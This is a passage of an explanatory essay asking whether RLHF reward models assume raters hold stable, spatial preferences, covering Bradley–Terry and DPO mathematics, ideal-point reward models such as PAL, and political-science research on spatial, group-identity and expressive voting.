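# Do reward models wrongly assume that people have stable, spatial preferences?

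## What a reward model assumes about its raters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an AI system's answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. Developers fit the network to human judgments, mostly choices between two answers to the same question, and then train the AI system to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant after OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Developers use human judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, and because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

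The method depends on what a comparison reveals about the person who made it, and political scientists have long disagreed about what votes and survey answers reveal in the same way. A standard reward model is a utility model, which gives each answer one number for how much people value it. It contains no information about its raters, the people who compare the answers. A spatial model gives every option and every person a position, and each person prefers the options closest to their own. One way to extend the political scientists' dispute to AI is to object that reward models treat people as holding fixed positions in a space of opinions, but this describes a spatial model. The two kinds of model coincide only if all raters share the same favorite position, because closeness to that point would then serve as a score for everybody. The reward model's assumption is stronger in one respect,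 since it allows only one ranking of the answers, while a spatial model allows two people to rank them in opposite orders, each for good reason.

### From a click to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the United States should admit more immigrants, and it drafts two answers. Answer A opens with labor shortages and economic growth and refers to "undocumented" workers. Answer B opens with housing costs and wages and refers to "illegal" workers. Both also mention the other side's arguments. A rater compares them and picks A.

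Some interfaces let raters give more detail than a choice between two answers. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without one, which Anthropic used in early work on its Claude models. Developers usually keep only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer for training. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how RLHF combines conflicting judgments, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that when several raters judge the same pair, many prominent projects take the majority's choice and discard the split as noise. Raters' reasons for their choices are not recorded.

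A formula from 1952 then turns such records into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it for ranking items by paired comparisons, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess players in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley–Terry model is then

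P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If A's score exceeds B's by 1, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

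To fit the model, developers adjust the network until the clicks in the data look as probable as possible. In one line, they minimize

loss = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with the sum running over all recorded comparisons. If the network currently puts A ahead by 1, a click on A adds 0.31 to the loss and a click on B adds 1.31, so surprising clicks push harder on the scores. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

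Real data sets almost never contain a hundred clicks on one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest that ranks whole AI systems by the same formula. The arena data it cites covered 130 systems and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each system appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modeling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to score it by its wins, so the network has to infer the score from the text, using whatever features predicted clicks on other answers. One click on A therefore raises the scores of many answers that resemble A, whether in argument or in vocabulary.

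In the last stage, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the system more likely to give high-scoring answers. To keep the system from changing too much, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new system's answer probabilities are from the old one's. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose the old system was equally likely to give A or B, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the new system gives A 73% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.2, the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1, so it gives A more than 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in scores shifts a lot of probability, which also magnifies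 the effect of small errors in the scores.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same end without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the algebra. Solving the ideal solution above for the score gives

r(answer) = β log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the question.

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can put what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the AI system directly on the clicks, using its own probabilities in place of the scores. That removes one source of error, a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers. But DPO still converts comparisons into scores in the same way, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, so any complaint about how Bradley–Terry treats raters also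 applies to DPO.

### Four assumptions in one score

Complaints of this kind often run together four assumptions that can fail separately.

The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of which answer it is compared with, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats a third answer, C, 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. The formula therefore can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Raheja and Pochhi explain such circles by different attributes deciding different comparisons. Even a rater with perfectly settled opinions could prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A because it is shorter.

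The score is also the same for every rater, since r(A) has no term for who is rating. Halpern and colleagues describe the raters in this scheme as interchangeable, with their disagreements treated as noisy measurements of a common truth. This assumption can fail even when the previous one holds, because a hundred raters might each have a consistent private score for every answer and still disagree about immigration. The Bradley–Terry model can be extended with terms for individual judges, and Hamilton and colleagues list such versions, but the standard reward model leaves these terms out.

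Developers assume that preferences are stable over time and wording when they use a reward model's scores months later, for other phrasings of the question, as if the same people would still choose the same way. The formula itself doesn't require this, since a fitted model describes only the choices raters made on the day, under the instructions they had. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the textbook, Lambert doubts that raters would still choose the same way, because preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on context and framing. The lecture also claims that essentially none of the conditions under which economists can represent a person's preferences by a single utility function hold in RLHF. How badly they fail will depend on the topic, for example whether a rater is comparing two recipes or two answers on immigration.

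The last assumption is that the score depends only on the answer's content, meaning what it claims and recommends. This assumption comes more from how developers interpret the score than from the mathematics. The network receives the whole text, including words like "undocumented" and "illegal", which can act as group cues that signal which side an answer belongs to. If a cue predicts raters' clicks, fitting will raise the score of answers that contain it, and nothing in the loss prevents this. A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices very well even when the content assumption is false, so high accuracy on new comparisons is not evidence that the raters were judging content.

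### Disagreement as noise

If A has the higher score for everyone, we need to explain why 27 raters chose B. The usual explanation is a random-utility model, in which each choice reflects a shared score plus a random disturbance. As Sun and colleagues spell out, this requires every answer to have a fixed true score. Each rater perceives that score plus a personal bias and chooses the answer with the higher perceived score. It also requires the difference between a rater's two biases to follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. A randomly drawn rater picks A unless their net bias toward B is larger than A's lead, so the probability of picking A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

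The strongest assumption in this version is that a rater's bias is drawn independently for every pair of answers. A rater who prefers the restrictive answer on immigration would then be no more likely than anyone else to prefer the conservative answer on gun control. This assumption fits random error, but not political disagreement if people's views are correlated across issues.

An older reading places the noise inside a single person. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive the strength of each item with some error and report whichever seems stronger at that moment. Hamilton and colleagues show that normally distributed errors lead to Thurstone's own model and that errors from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, lead to Bradley–Terry. With one anonymous click per rater, we can't tell from the data which reading is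 right. Seventy-three people who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B produce the same record as a hundred people who all waver and choose A 73% of the time. The fitted gap between A and B is 1 in both cases, although the first group has a political conflict and the second hardly has opinions.

A developer could reply that none of this psychology is necessary, but the alternatives all keep a single order of answers for everyone, which is the part in dispute. Hamilton and colleagues collect many other routes to the formula, several of which make no mention of minds. One starts from the requirement that an item's total number of wins contain all the information about its strength. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, and in more than 12,000 experimental runs they tested ordinary classifiers as a workable substitute for the Bradley–Terry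 loss. These arguments defend the logistic curve well, but its exact shape hardly matters, since Thurstone's version usually gives very similar fits. Halpern and colleagues grant that the single-order approach has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Where raters disagree, fitting one score settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody chose openly.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

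Developers rely less on human ratings than they did in 2022. For mathematics and programming, they now prefer to have a program compute the reward, by comparing the result with a known answer or running tests on the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, since a program gives the same score every time and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The guide concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and the immigration question, for example, has no known answer to compare a response with.

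In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, Lambert and Timbers review the published training recipes of recent models. Lambert guesses that developers still use some human preference data, but that synthetic data has a much bigger role and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes, and that preferences now enter through the reward in the reinforcement learning stage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives human data a larger role, reporting that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, but notes that they disclose little. The podcast is probably the better guide to the proportions because it draws on this year's technical reports, though most of those describe open-weight models.

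Closed laboratories disclose little about their use of human preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve the company's models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model that Google has since replaced, includes human preference data among the training materials. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI employs people to rate ChatGPT's answers, and that they cheated by using AI. None of these companies says how much human preference data it uses, and according to Lambert's textbook, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

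AI judges fill much of the gap. Under Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI system compares answers against written principles. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes another approach, in which an AI judge marks each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Professionals are now paid to write such lists. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed standards for what made an answer ideal. Mercor, the company that hired them, says about 30,000 professionals are on its platform each week.

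These methods still rely on human judgment, but at an earlier point. Someone has to decide what a good answer on immigration contains, and one rubric then applies to every user, much as one score did. Halpern and colleagues make the same observation about Constitutional AI, whose principles also come from combining people's preferences. A written criterion has the advantage that others can read it and object, whereas a click on A has to be interpreted, and political science offers three rival accounts of what it means.

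On the spatial account, the rater chooses A because it is closer than B to their settled position on immigration. On the identity account, the rater chooses A because it sounds like their own side, whatever it recommends. On the constructed-preference account, the rater had no settled view and formed one while answering, based on what the question and the two texts brought to mind.

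## The case that people choose by closeness to a fixed position

In its strongest form, the spatial account explains disagreement without treating anyone as mistaken. Two raters can read the same pair of answers on immigration carefully, agree about what each answer recommends, and still choose differently because they want different things. Each rater would make the same choice next month, and that choice would help predict the rater's choice on gun control. The account only requires people to choose as if they had a number in their heads for their position, even if they don't.

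### From shops on a street to the median voter

The geometry comes from the economist Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 imagined two shops on a single street. Customers buy from the nearer shop, so each owner gains by moving toward the other, and both end up side by side in the middle. Hotelling remarked that American parties drift together in the same way. Duncan Black built a theory of committees on this geometry in 1948, and Anthony Downs applied it to elections in 1957, placing voters and parties on a line from left to right.

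Black's main result, the median voter result, needs preferences to be single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a single order so that each person has a favorite and likes the options less and less as one moves away from it in either direction. Suppose five committee members want the country to admit 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 million immigrants a year. The median member wants 1.0 million, and that figure beats every other in a majority vote. The median member and the two below prefer it to anything higher, while the median member and the two above prefer it to anything lower.

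These five people disagree by a factor of four, yet their majority votes never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If they all judge by plain distance, the proposal nearer to 1.0 million wins any two-way vote. Cycles become possible when opinions differ along two or more dimensions instead of a single line, even if every voter is perfectly consistent.

### What a rater's position adds to the formula

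The step from this theory to a reward model takes a few lines of algebra. Put the answers on a line where higher numbers mean admitting more immigrants, with A at position a, B at position b, and the rater's ideal point at x. Let the rater's utility fall with the square of the distance, so that A is worth −(x − a)² to them and B is worth −(x − b)². Subtracting one from the other gives

−(x − a)² + (x − b)² = 2x(a − b) − (a² − b²) = 2(a − b)(x − m),

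where m = (a + b)/2 is the midpoint between the two answers. Passing this difference through the logistic function, as Bradley–Terry does with its score gap, gives

P(a rater at x picks A) = σ(2(a − b)(x − m)).

The factor 2(a − b) measures how far apart the answers are, and x − m measures how far the rater is to one side of the midpoint. A rater at the midpoint is indifferent, and so is every rater when the two answers are at the same position.

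Political scientists use this formula to estimate legislators' positions from their votes on bills. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) points out that the formula is mathematically equivalent to a standard model from educational testing. In that model, x is a student's ability, m is a question's difficulty, and 2(a − b) is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

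The gap 2(a − b)(x − m) depends on the rater's ideal point x and changes sign when x crosses the midpoint m, whereas the Bradley–Terry gap r(A) − r(B) is the same for every rater. If all raters share the same ideal point x₀, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with r(A) = −(x₀ − a)².

Suppose A sits at 0.5 and B at −0.5, so the midpoint is 0 and a person at x picks A with probability σ(2x). Maria, at x = 1, picks A 88% of the time, and Tom, at x = −0.5, picks it 27% of the time. If they make the same number of choices, A wins about 57% of them. A standard reward model would then fit a reward gap of 0.30 and predict 57% for each person, which is too low for Maria and too high for Tom. The same can happen with style. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and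 another who prefers casual ones. A shared score rates the two styles almost equally and satisfies neither user.

A third answer, C, sits at position 2 and calls for admitting far more people. The midpoint between A and C is 1.25, and the probability of picking C over A is σ(3(x − 1.25)). Tom almost never picks C. Maria picks it only 32% of the time, even though it leans her way, because it goes further than she wants. A rater who simply rewarded the more pro-immigration answer would choose C, so an answer that overshoots is one case where closeness and loyalty to a side predict different choices.

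The algebra also yields a prediction that doesn't need anyone to know where the answers stand. Multiplying out −(x − a)² gives 2xa − a² − x², and the last term cancels in any comparison. If x̄ is the average rater's position and d is how far one rater stands from it, that rater's score for an answer at a is

(2x̄a − a²) + 2da.

The part in brackets is the same for all raters, and the rest is a personal slope. If raters choose by closeness and their positions differ, giving each rater a personal slope should improve predictions of their clicks.

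### Ideal points inside reward models

In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) built such a model for AI feedback. They started from the work of the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who introduced ideal points to the study of preference, and reinterpreted the standard reward model as a special case in which the difference between two scores represents a difference between two distances.

PAL has to learn both the space and each person's position in it. A language model turns each question and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, but the distance between embeddings may not match what people regard as similar. So PAL trains a small network to map embeddings into a new space where distance predicts choices. Letting each user's position be anywhere in that space would take a lot of data per person, so PAL learns a few prototype positions and makes each user a weighted average of them,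 with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. With three prototypes, every user lies somewhere in a triangle. To place a new user, PAL keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, from a small number of comparisons. A second version lets a user's ideal point change with the question, which seems necessary for predicting the same person's choices about both recipes and immigration policy.

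PAL works well when the researchers build the disagreement into the data. They simulated users with different interests, such as art or math, and accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the number of groups. They also added color filters to pairs of images and gave two groups of users opposite tastes in color. PAL predicted 95.2% of these users' choices, against 75.4% for a model with a single preference.

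On real human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, however, letting people have different ideal points barely improved accuracy. PAL was right 59.3% of the time with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data. The summary project gave its raters strict rubrics and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. In a large image data set whose raters also had a rubric, people who judged the same pair disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs. They argue that judgments made under a strict rubric reflect its criteria rather than the raters' own preferences. That explanation is reasonable, but it means PAL shows that one can fit ideal points and provides little evidence that raters have them.

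Later work has kept PAL in use, often as a baseline for newer methods, and has loosened its link to spatial theory. The conference version (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to personalize a reward model from few examples. The implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) scores an answer by its dot product with the user's ideal point. Unless all the embeddings have the same length, this score has no peak, and an answer further in the user's direction always scores higher. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses the angle between the answer and the ideal point, which does have a peak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adapts PAL to people for whom it has no choice data. A network predicts their weights from their five most recent posts, so their positions come from what they wrote rather than from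 their choices.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward functions that together account for conflicting judgments. Each function is consistent, but none is tied to a particular rater, so the method doesn't have to assume that any individual is consistent or has a fixed position.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues tested whether personal deviations improve predictions at all. Their model combines a direction in embedding space shared by everyone with a deviation for each person, as in the formula above. They fitted it to 200 people from Community Alignment, a data set from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The shared direction predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model. Deleting every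 personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Personal deviations brought no gain even for people with more than 250 comparisons each. For new users, a deviation learned from five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than the shared direction alone, and more data only brought them back level with it.

The result was the same in PRISM, a collection of feedback on value-laden conversations with participants from 75 countries. A direction fitted to a person predicted their choices about as well as one fitted to a random stranger. PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person, so a failure there is less surprising.

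The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On synthetic users with planted tastes, using each person's own direction predicted their choices correctly 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. Planting a preference in PRISM's embeddings raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues report that a bug in the released data processing affected the published accuracies of LoRe, an earlier method of this kind, and that they could not reproduce its higher figures.

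This is the most direct evidence against the spatial account in AI feedback, because Eldagla and colleagues looked for the personal slope and didn't find it. It is weaker evidence that people have no positions at all. The researchers grant that they could have missed preferences that are faint or that the embeddings encode differently. They also took their embeddings from an existing single-score reward model, which was trained to predict what everyone likes and may have kept little information about how people's preferences differ.

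### How well one line describes the public

Political surveys are a better place to look for fixed positions because they ask the same person about dozens of policies. But a mixture of liberal and conservative answers can come from a centrist, from someone with strong but unusual views, or from someone clicking at random. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these groups in *Moderates*.

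Their method relies on the fact that a position on a line allows only some patterns of answers. Suppose three yes-or-no questions are ordered by how far right a person must be to give the conservative answer, starting with the furthest right. Someone on the line who answers the first conservatively must also answer the other two conservatively. Of the eight possible sets of answers, only four fit: all liberal, conservative on the last question only, conservative on the last two, and all conservative. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Moderate voters matter* (2023), Fowler gives the example of the minimum wage. A person who wants to raise it to $15 should also accept $14, and someone who says yes to $15, no to $14 and yes to $13 is probably not paying attention.

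Real answers are noisier than this, so the researchers gave each type of respondent a probability of answering question j in a particular way.

| Type of respondent | Probability of a given answer to question j | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | σ(βⱼ(x − αⱼ)), where x is the person's position | 72.8% |
| Idiosyncratic | λⱼ, the same for everyone of this type | 20.7% |
| Inattentive | 1/2 on every question | 6.5% |

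The spatial row is the formula derived above, with βⱼ in place of 2(a − b) and αⱼ in place of the midpoint. The researchers estimated all the quantities together, then calculated how probable each person's whole set of answers would be under each type. They applied this method to 285,485 respondents in American election surveys from 2010 to 2018, with at least 20 policy questions per survey. The spatial share ranged from 62% to 82% across surveys.

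As a check, Fowler and colleagues used a 2010 survey that asked about both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15. Spatial respondents near the middle were much more likely than others to reject both, as expected of centrists. Inattentive respondents were about equally likely to give any combination of answers, including support for both, but there were only 10 of them among 770 people. Fowler and colleagues suspect that nobody answers by recalling an ideological score. They claim only that a position on one line is the best summary of most people's answers.

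Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, argue that the method classifies voters as spatial whether or not they are. The idiosyncratic type has one probability per question, so everyone in it must share a single profile of opinions. An abortion opponent who is otherwise liberal and an abortion-rights supporter who is otherwise conservative can't both fit that profile. The method assigns people who fit no type well to the closest match, which is usually the spatial type because it allows positions anywhere along a line, while the idiosyncratic type allows only one point.

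The critics demonstrated the problem with simulated voters. In one group of 5,000, a person's view in one policy area gave no information about their views in the other 14. The method classed 75% of them as spatial, and 44% as spatial moderates. Among simulated voters whose views did follow one line, it classed 94% as spatial. In another test, the critics generated everyone's answers by a single process that matched the correlations in the real surveys, and the method returned about the same shares as it had for the real public. The critique is convincing, because a method that classes three quarters of voters as spatial when none are can't support the 72.8% figure. This doesn't show that the true share is small.

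The other studies that Broockman and Lauderdale collect do suggest that a single dimension misses most of the variation in people's opinions. With standard statistical methods, one dimension explains about 30% of the variation in expressed opinions. In a study that surveyed the same people repeatedly, the liberal–conservative dimension explained about 25% of the variation that stayed stable over time.

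That last number also means that about three quarters of the stable variation consists of views that people keep although their general ideology doesn't predict them. A conservative who supports abortion rights every time somebody asks has a fixed position on abortion, and can judge answers about abortion by closeness to it. A defender of the spatial account can therefore replace the single line with a fixed position on each issue. But developers of a reward model could then infer little about a rater's view of immigration from their clicks on gun control, and would need comparisons from each rater on every topic that matters.

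### Whether people share a map and stay put on it

The spatial formula also assumes that an answer's position is the same for every reader and that a rater's own position stays fixed during rating. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A political spectrograph*, measured both positions in a survey of 508 Americans, with 100-point sliders from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

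Respondents placed themselves on a slider at the start of the survey and again at the end, after reading and judging dozens of political claims. On average, they moved 5.25 points. The labels "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal" were about 16 points apart, so the average shift was about a third of that distance. This is good evidence that people don't invent a new general position whenever someone asks. But respondents gave both answers in a single sitting, and some may have remembered where they had put the slider. The result also can't address the instability that other researchers find in answers to policy questions over years.

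A stable place on the line is also an imperfect guide to policy views. Self-placement explained 61% of the variation in people's average agreement with ten policy statements. That is much higher than the 25% to 30% in the studies above, partly because averaging ten answers cancels out people's unusual views on single issues. Answers on some individual issues were only weakly related to self-placement. People who called themselves conservative often agreed with the liberal position on regulating corporations, and agreement on global trade varied little from left to right.

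Respondents then placed 30 statements from a pool of 68 on the liberal–conservative scale. Liberals and conservatives put them in the same places on average. Individual placements of the same statement still varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points, so two raters could easily put statements with similar positions in opposite orders. Sabin-Miller and colleagues think most people use the scale as a language for communicating opinions that they formed in some other way. If so, people can accurately judge where a statement falls on the scale without using its position to decide whether they prefer it.

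The survey asked people where they would place each statement and, separately, whether they agreed with it. Agreement with centrist statements peaked among people in the center, as closeness predicts. Agreement with liberal statements rose steadily toward the liberal end, and agreement with conservative statements toward the conservative end. Closeness could produce that rise, but so could loyalty to a side. Only closeness predicts that people at the far left would agree less with mildly liberal statements than moderate liberals do. The survey's averages can't show whether this happened because they combine mild and extreme statements.

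Some respondents, chosen at random, saw each statement with the speaker's party attached, as in "A Democrat says". The labels made almost no difference to where people placed the statements or how much they agreed with them. The exception was that strong Republicans disagreed somewhat more with liberal statements when they were labeled as a Democrat's, but this effect did not appear in an earlier sample of 296 people. The result supports the spatial account less than it seems to, because the liberal statements always came from Democrats and the conservative ones from Republicans. Readers who could already tell the side from the wording learned nothing from the label, and nobody had to judge a liberal statement from a Republican.

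## The case that choices express group membership

A rater who picks answer A on immigration may be siding with a group rather than comparing positions. Political scientists make two separate claims of this sort. The identity claim is that people take their positions from the groups they belong to. The expressive claim is that people choose an option to express who they are, and care much less about its consequences.

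Either claim can be true without the other. Maria might favor more immigration only because her party does, and still sincerely want a chatbot to argue for it. Tom might have worked out for himself that he wants less immigration, yet pick A because picking B would feel like betraying his friends. Only Maria's click records what she wants from an answer, even though her view came from her party.

### Favoritism between arbitrary groups

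The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favor their own group. In 1971 Tajfel, Billig and Bundy published experiments whose design has become standard in social psychology. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas recount in *Minimal Group Effect*, the researchers asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then privately told each participant which group their answers had supposedly put them in, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each participant divided money between other people, knowing only the recipients' code numbers and groups.

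Tajfel and colleagues found that participants favored their own group even though they gained nothing personally. Suppose one option gives a member of your group 12 points and an outsider 11, while another gives them 8 and 3. Your group earns more from the first option but has a bigger lead with the second. The wish for a bigger lead had the clearest effect on participants' choices, even when it cost their group money.

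In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) explain the results with social identity theory. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others. In the experiments, participants could compare the groups only by money. Tajfel and Turner acknowledge that fairness also influenced the choices, so participants did not simply give their own group as much as possible.

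Critics suspected that the participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority guessed the hypothesis, and not all of them acted on it. The effect has also replicated well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries tested, though its size varied. They also describe a meta-analysis in which reminders of loyalty increased the bias and reminders of equality reduced it.

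The cause is less certain. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, ran seven experiments with more than 1,400 people without dividing them into groups. Participants learned only whether another person's dot estimate, painting choice or coin flip matched their own. In the experiments that measured the difference, they gave 43.1% more money to people who matched them than to people who didn't. Some of the favoritism Tajfel attributed to group membership may therefore be a liking for similar individuals. A rater might likewise prefer an answer that sounds like them without thinking of any group, and the recorded choice would be the same either way.

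These experiments are about how people treat each other, while the identity claim is about what people think. Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, described in *Democracy for Realists* (Achen and Bartels 2016), is closer to that claim. Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On their own, they were right more than 99% of the time. When actors posing as fellow students gave a wrong answer first, a large majority went along with it at least once. But Asch's students answered in front of the others, whereas raters usually work alone, and some students admitted afterwards that they had known the answer was wrong.

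### Parties as teams

*The American Voter*, published by Angus Campbell and colleagues in 1960, brought groups into the study of national elections. In Achen and Bartels's summary, the typical American in its surveys had no clear, stable attitudes on major issues and thought about politics in terms of groups. Party identification, a lasting sense of belonging to a party, mattered most for votes and also shaped people's positions on issues.

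Achen and Bartels built a general theory of democracy on this idea. They argue that people more often choose a party because it seems to be for people like them, and then learn its positions. This differs from the conventional view, in which citizens start with policy preferences and choose the party that will carry them out. In Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016), Achen applies the theory to Donald Trump's proposed wall on the Mexican border. He doubts that large numbers of voters had long wanted a wall and finally found a candidate who agreed. In his view, many supporters of the wall got the idea from Trump.

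Achen and Bartels's main historical example is the American South, where white voters moved from the Democrats to the Republicans over half a century. In *Democracy for realists*, an essay adapted from their book of the same name, they point out that white Southerners with moderate racial views also left the Democrats, because they no longer felt the party belonged to people like them. The usual explanation for the shift is instead that white voters objected to the party's civil rights policies.

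The essay also describes a 1996 survey about the federal budget deficit. The deficit had fallen by more than half during Bill Clinton's first term, but most Republicans said it had grown. Moderately well-informed Republicans were less accurate than the least informed. Achen and Bartels argue that these Republicans knew enough to tell which answer suited their party but not which one was true.

The deficit example is useful because differences in values can't explain a mistake about a number. It doesn't settle whether these Republicans believed their answers or were just expressing support for their party. Group loyalty also doesn't imply that policy is irrelevant. A union member who follows the union's advice on labor law may take the same position they would have reached after a month of study. *The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior* (2018), a response to the book, adds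 that people vary in how strongly they identify with political groups, so group loyalty doesn't affect everyone equally.

A single survey can't answer the question of timing that the wall example raises, but experiments can, for instance by attaching different party labels to the same policy. *'Us versus Them'*, from the German business school Frankfurt School, reports an experiment that used no labels. Its researchers asked nearly 13,000 Americans about immigration, abortion, inequality and redistribution. Some participants thought of a social group they saw as a threat before answering, while others did so afterward. Changing the order shifted political beliefs. This is causal evidence that thinking about groups changes the positions people state, but it would also fit people who had no settled position and answered based on whatever was on their minds.

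Lilliana Mason's work on sorting supports a different conclusion from Achen and Bartels's, although people often cite them together. Sorting means that Democrats have become more uniformly liberal and Republicans more uniformly conservative. In *I Disrespectfully Agree*, Mason (2015) compares a partisan to a sports fan rather than to a banker choosing an investment. When a person's party and ideology line up, each identity reinforces the other, and the person becomes more biased and angrier at the other party, even if their opinions on policy don't change.

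Mason tested this on 9,858 respondents to American election surveys. People got a higher sorting score the better their party and ideology matched and the more strongly they held both identities. With issue positions held constant, going from the least to the most sorted raised the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 43% of its possible range, while going from the mildest to the most extreme issue positions raised it by 12%. Among strong partisans with average issue positions, the predicted chance of feeling angry at the other party's presidential candidate was 32% for the poorly sorted and 55% for the well sorted.

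These are correlations, and the issue measure covers only six topics. Mason also grants that the effects of sorting and party identity are hard to separate, because the sorting score includes the strength of party identity. Still, the results suggest that hostility between parties can grow much faster than disagreement about policy. A sorted rater might then reject an answer because it sounds like the other party, even if they agree with what it recommends. Achen and Bartels, by contrast, would expect the rater to agree with their own party.

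### Why one vote is cheap to give away

The expressive claim comes from economics. Brennan and Lomasky (1994), in *Democracy and Decision*, argue that fully rational voters won't reliably vote for the outcome they prefer, because a single vote almost never decides an election. In an earlier article, they describe voting, like speech, as an outlet for moral sentiments (quoted in Hudelson, 1987, *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting Behavior*).

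The economist Bryan Caplan puts the argument into a formula in the lecture notes *Expressive Voting*. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the outcome, I(A) what the voter gains if A wins, and E(A) what the voter gains just from voting for A. The voter chooses A over B if

p × I(A) + E(A) > p × I(B) + E(B).

Suppose one politician's policies are worth $1,000 more to you than a rival's, and your vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting for the better policies is then worth one cent to you. If you would pay more than a cent for the pleasure of supporting the rival because of their nicer smile, you vote for the rival. In a restaurant, by contrast, you almost certainly get the dish you order, so its value to you counts almost in full.

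Caplan shows that this can produce a unanimous vote for something nobody wants. Suppose each citizen gets $100 worth of patriotic feeling from voting for a war that would cost each of them $100,000. Everyone votes yes as long as the chance of one vote deciding the outcome is below 1 in 1,000, and everyone ends up $99,900 worse off.

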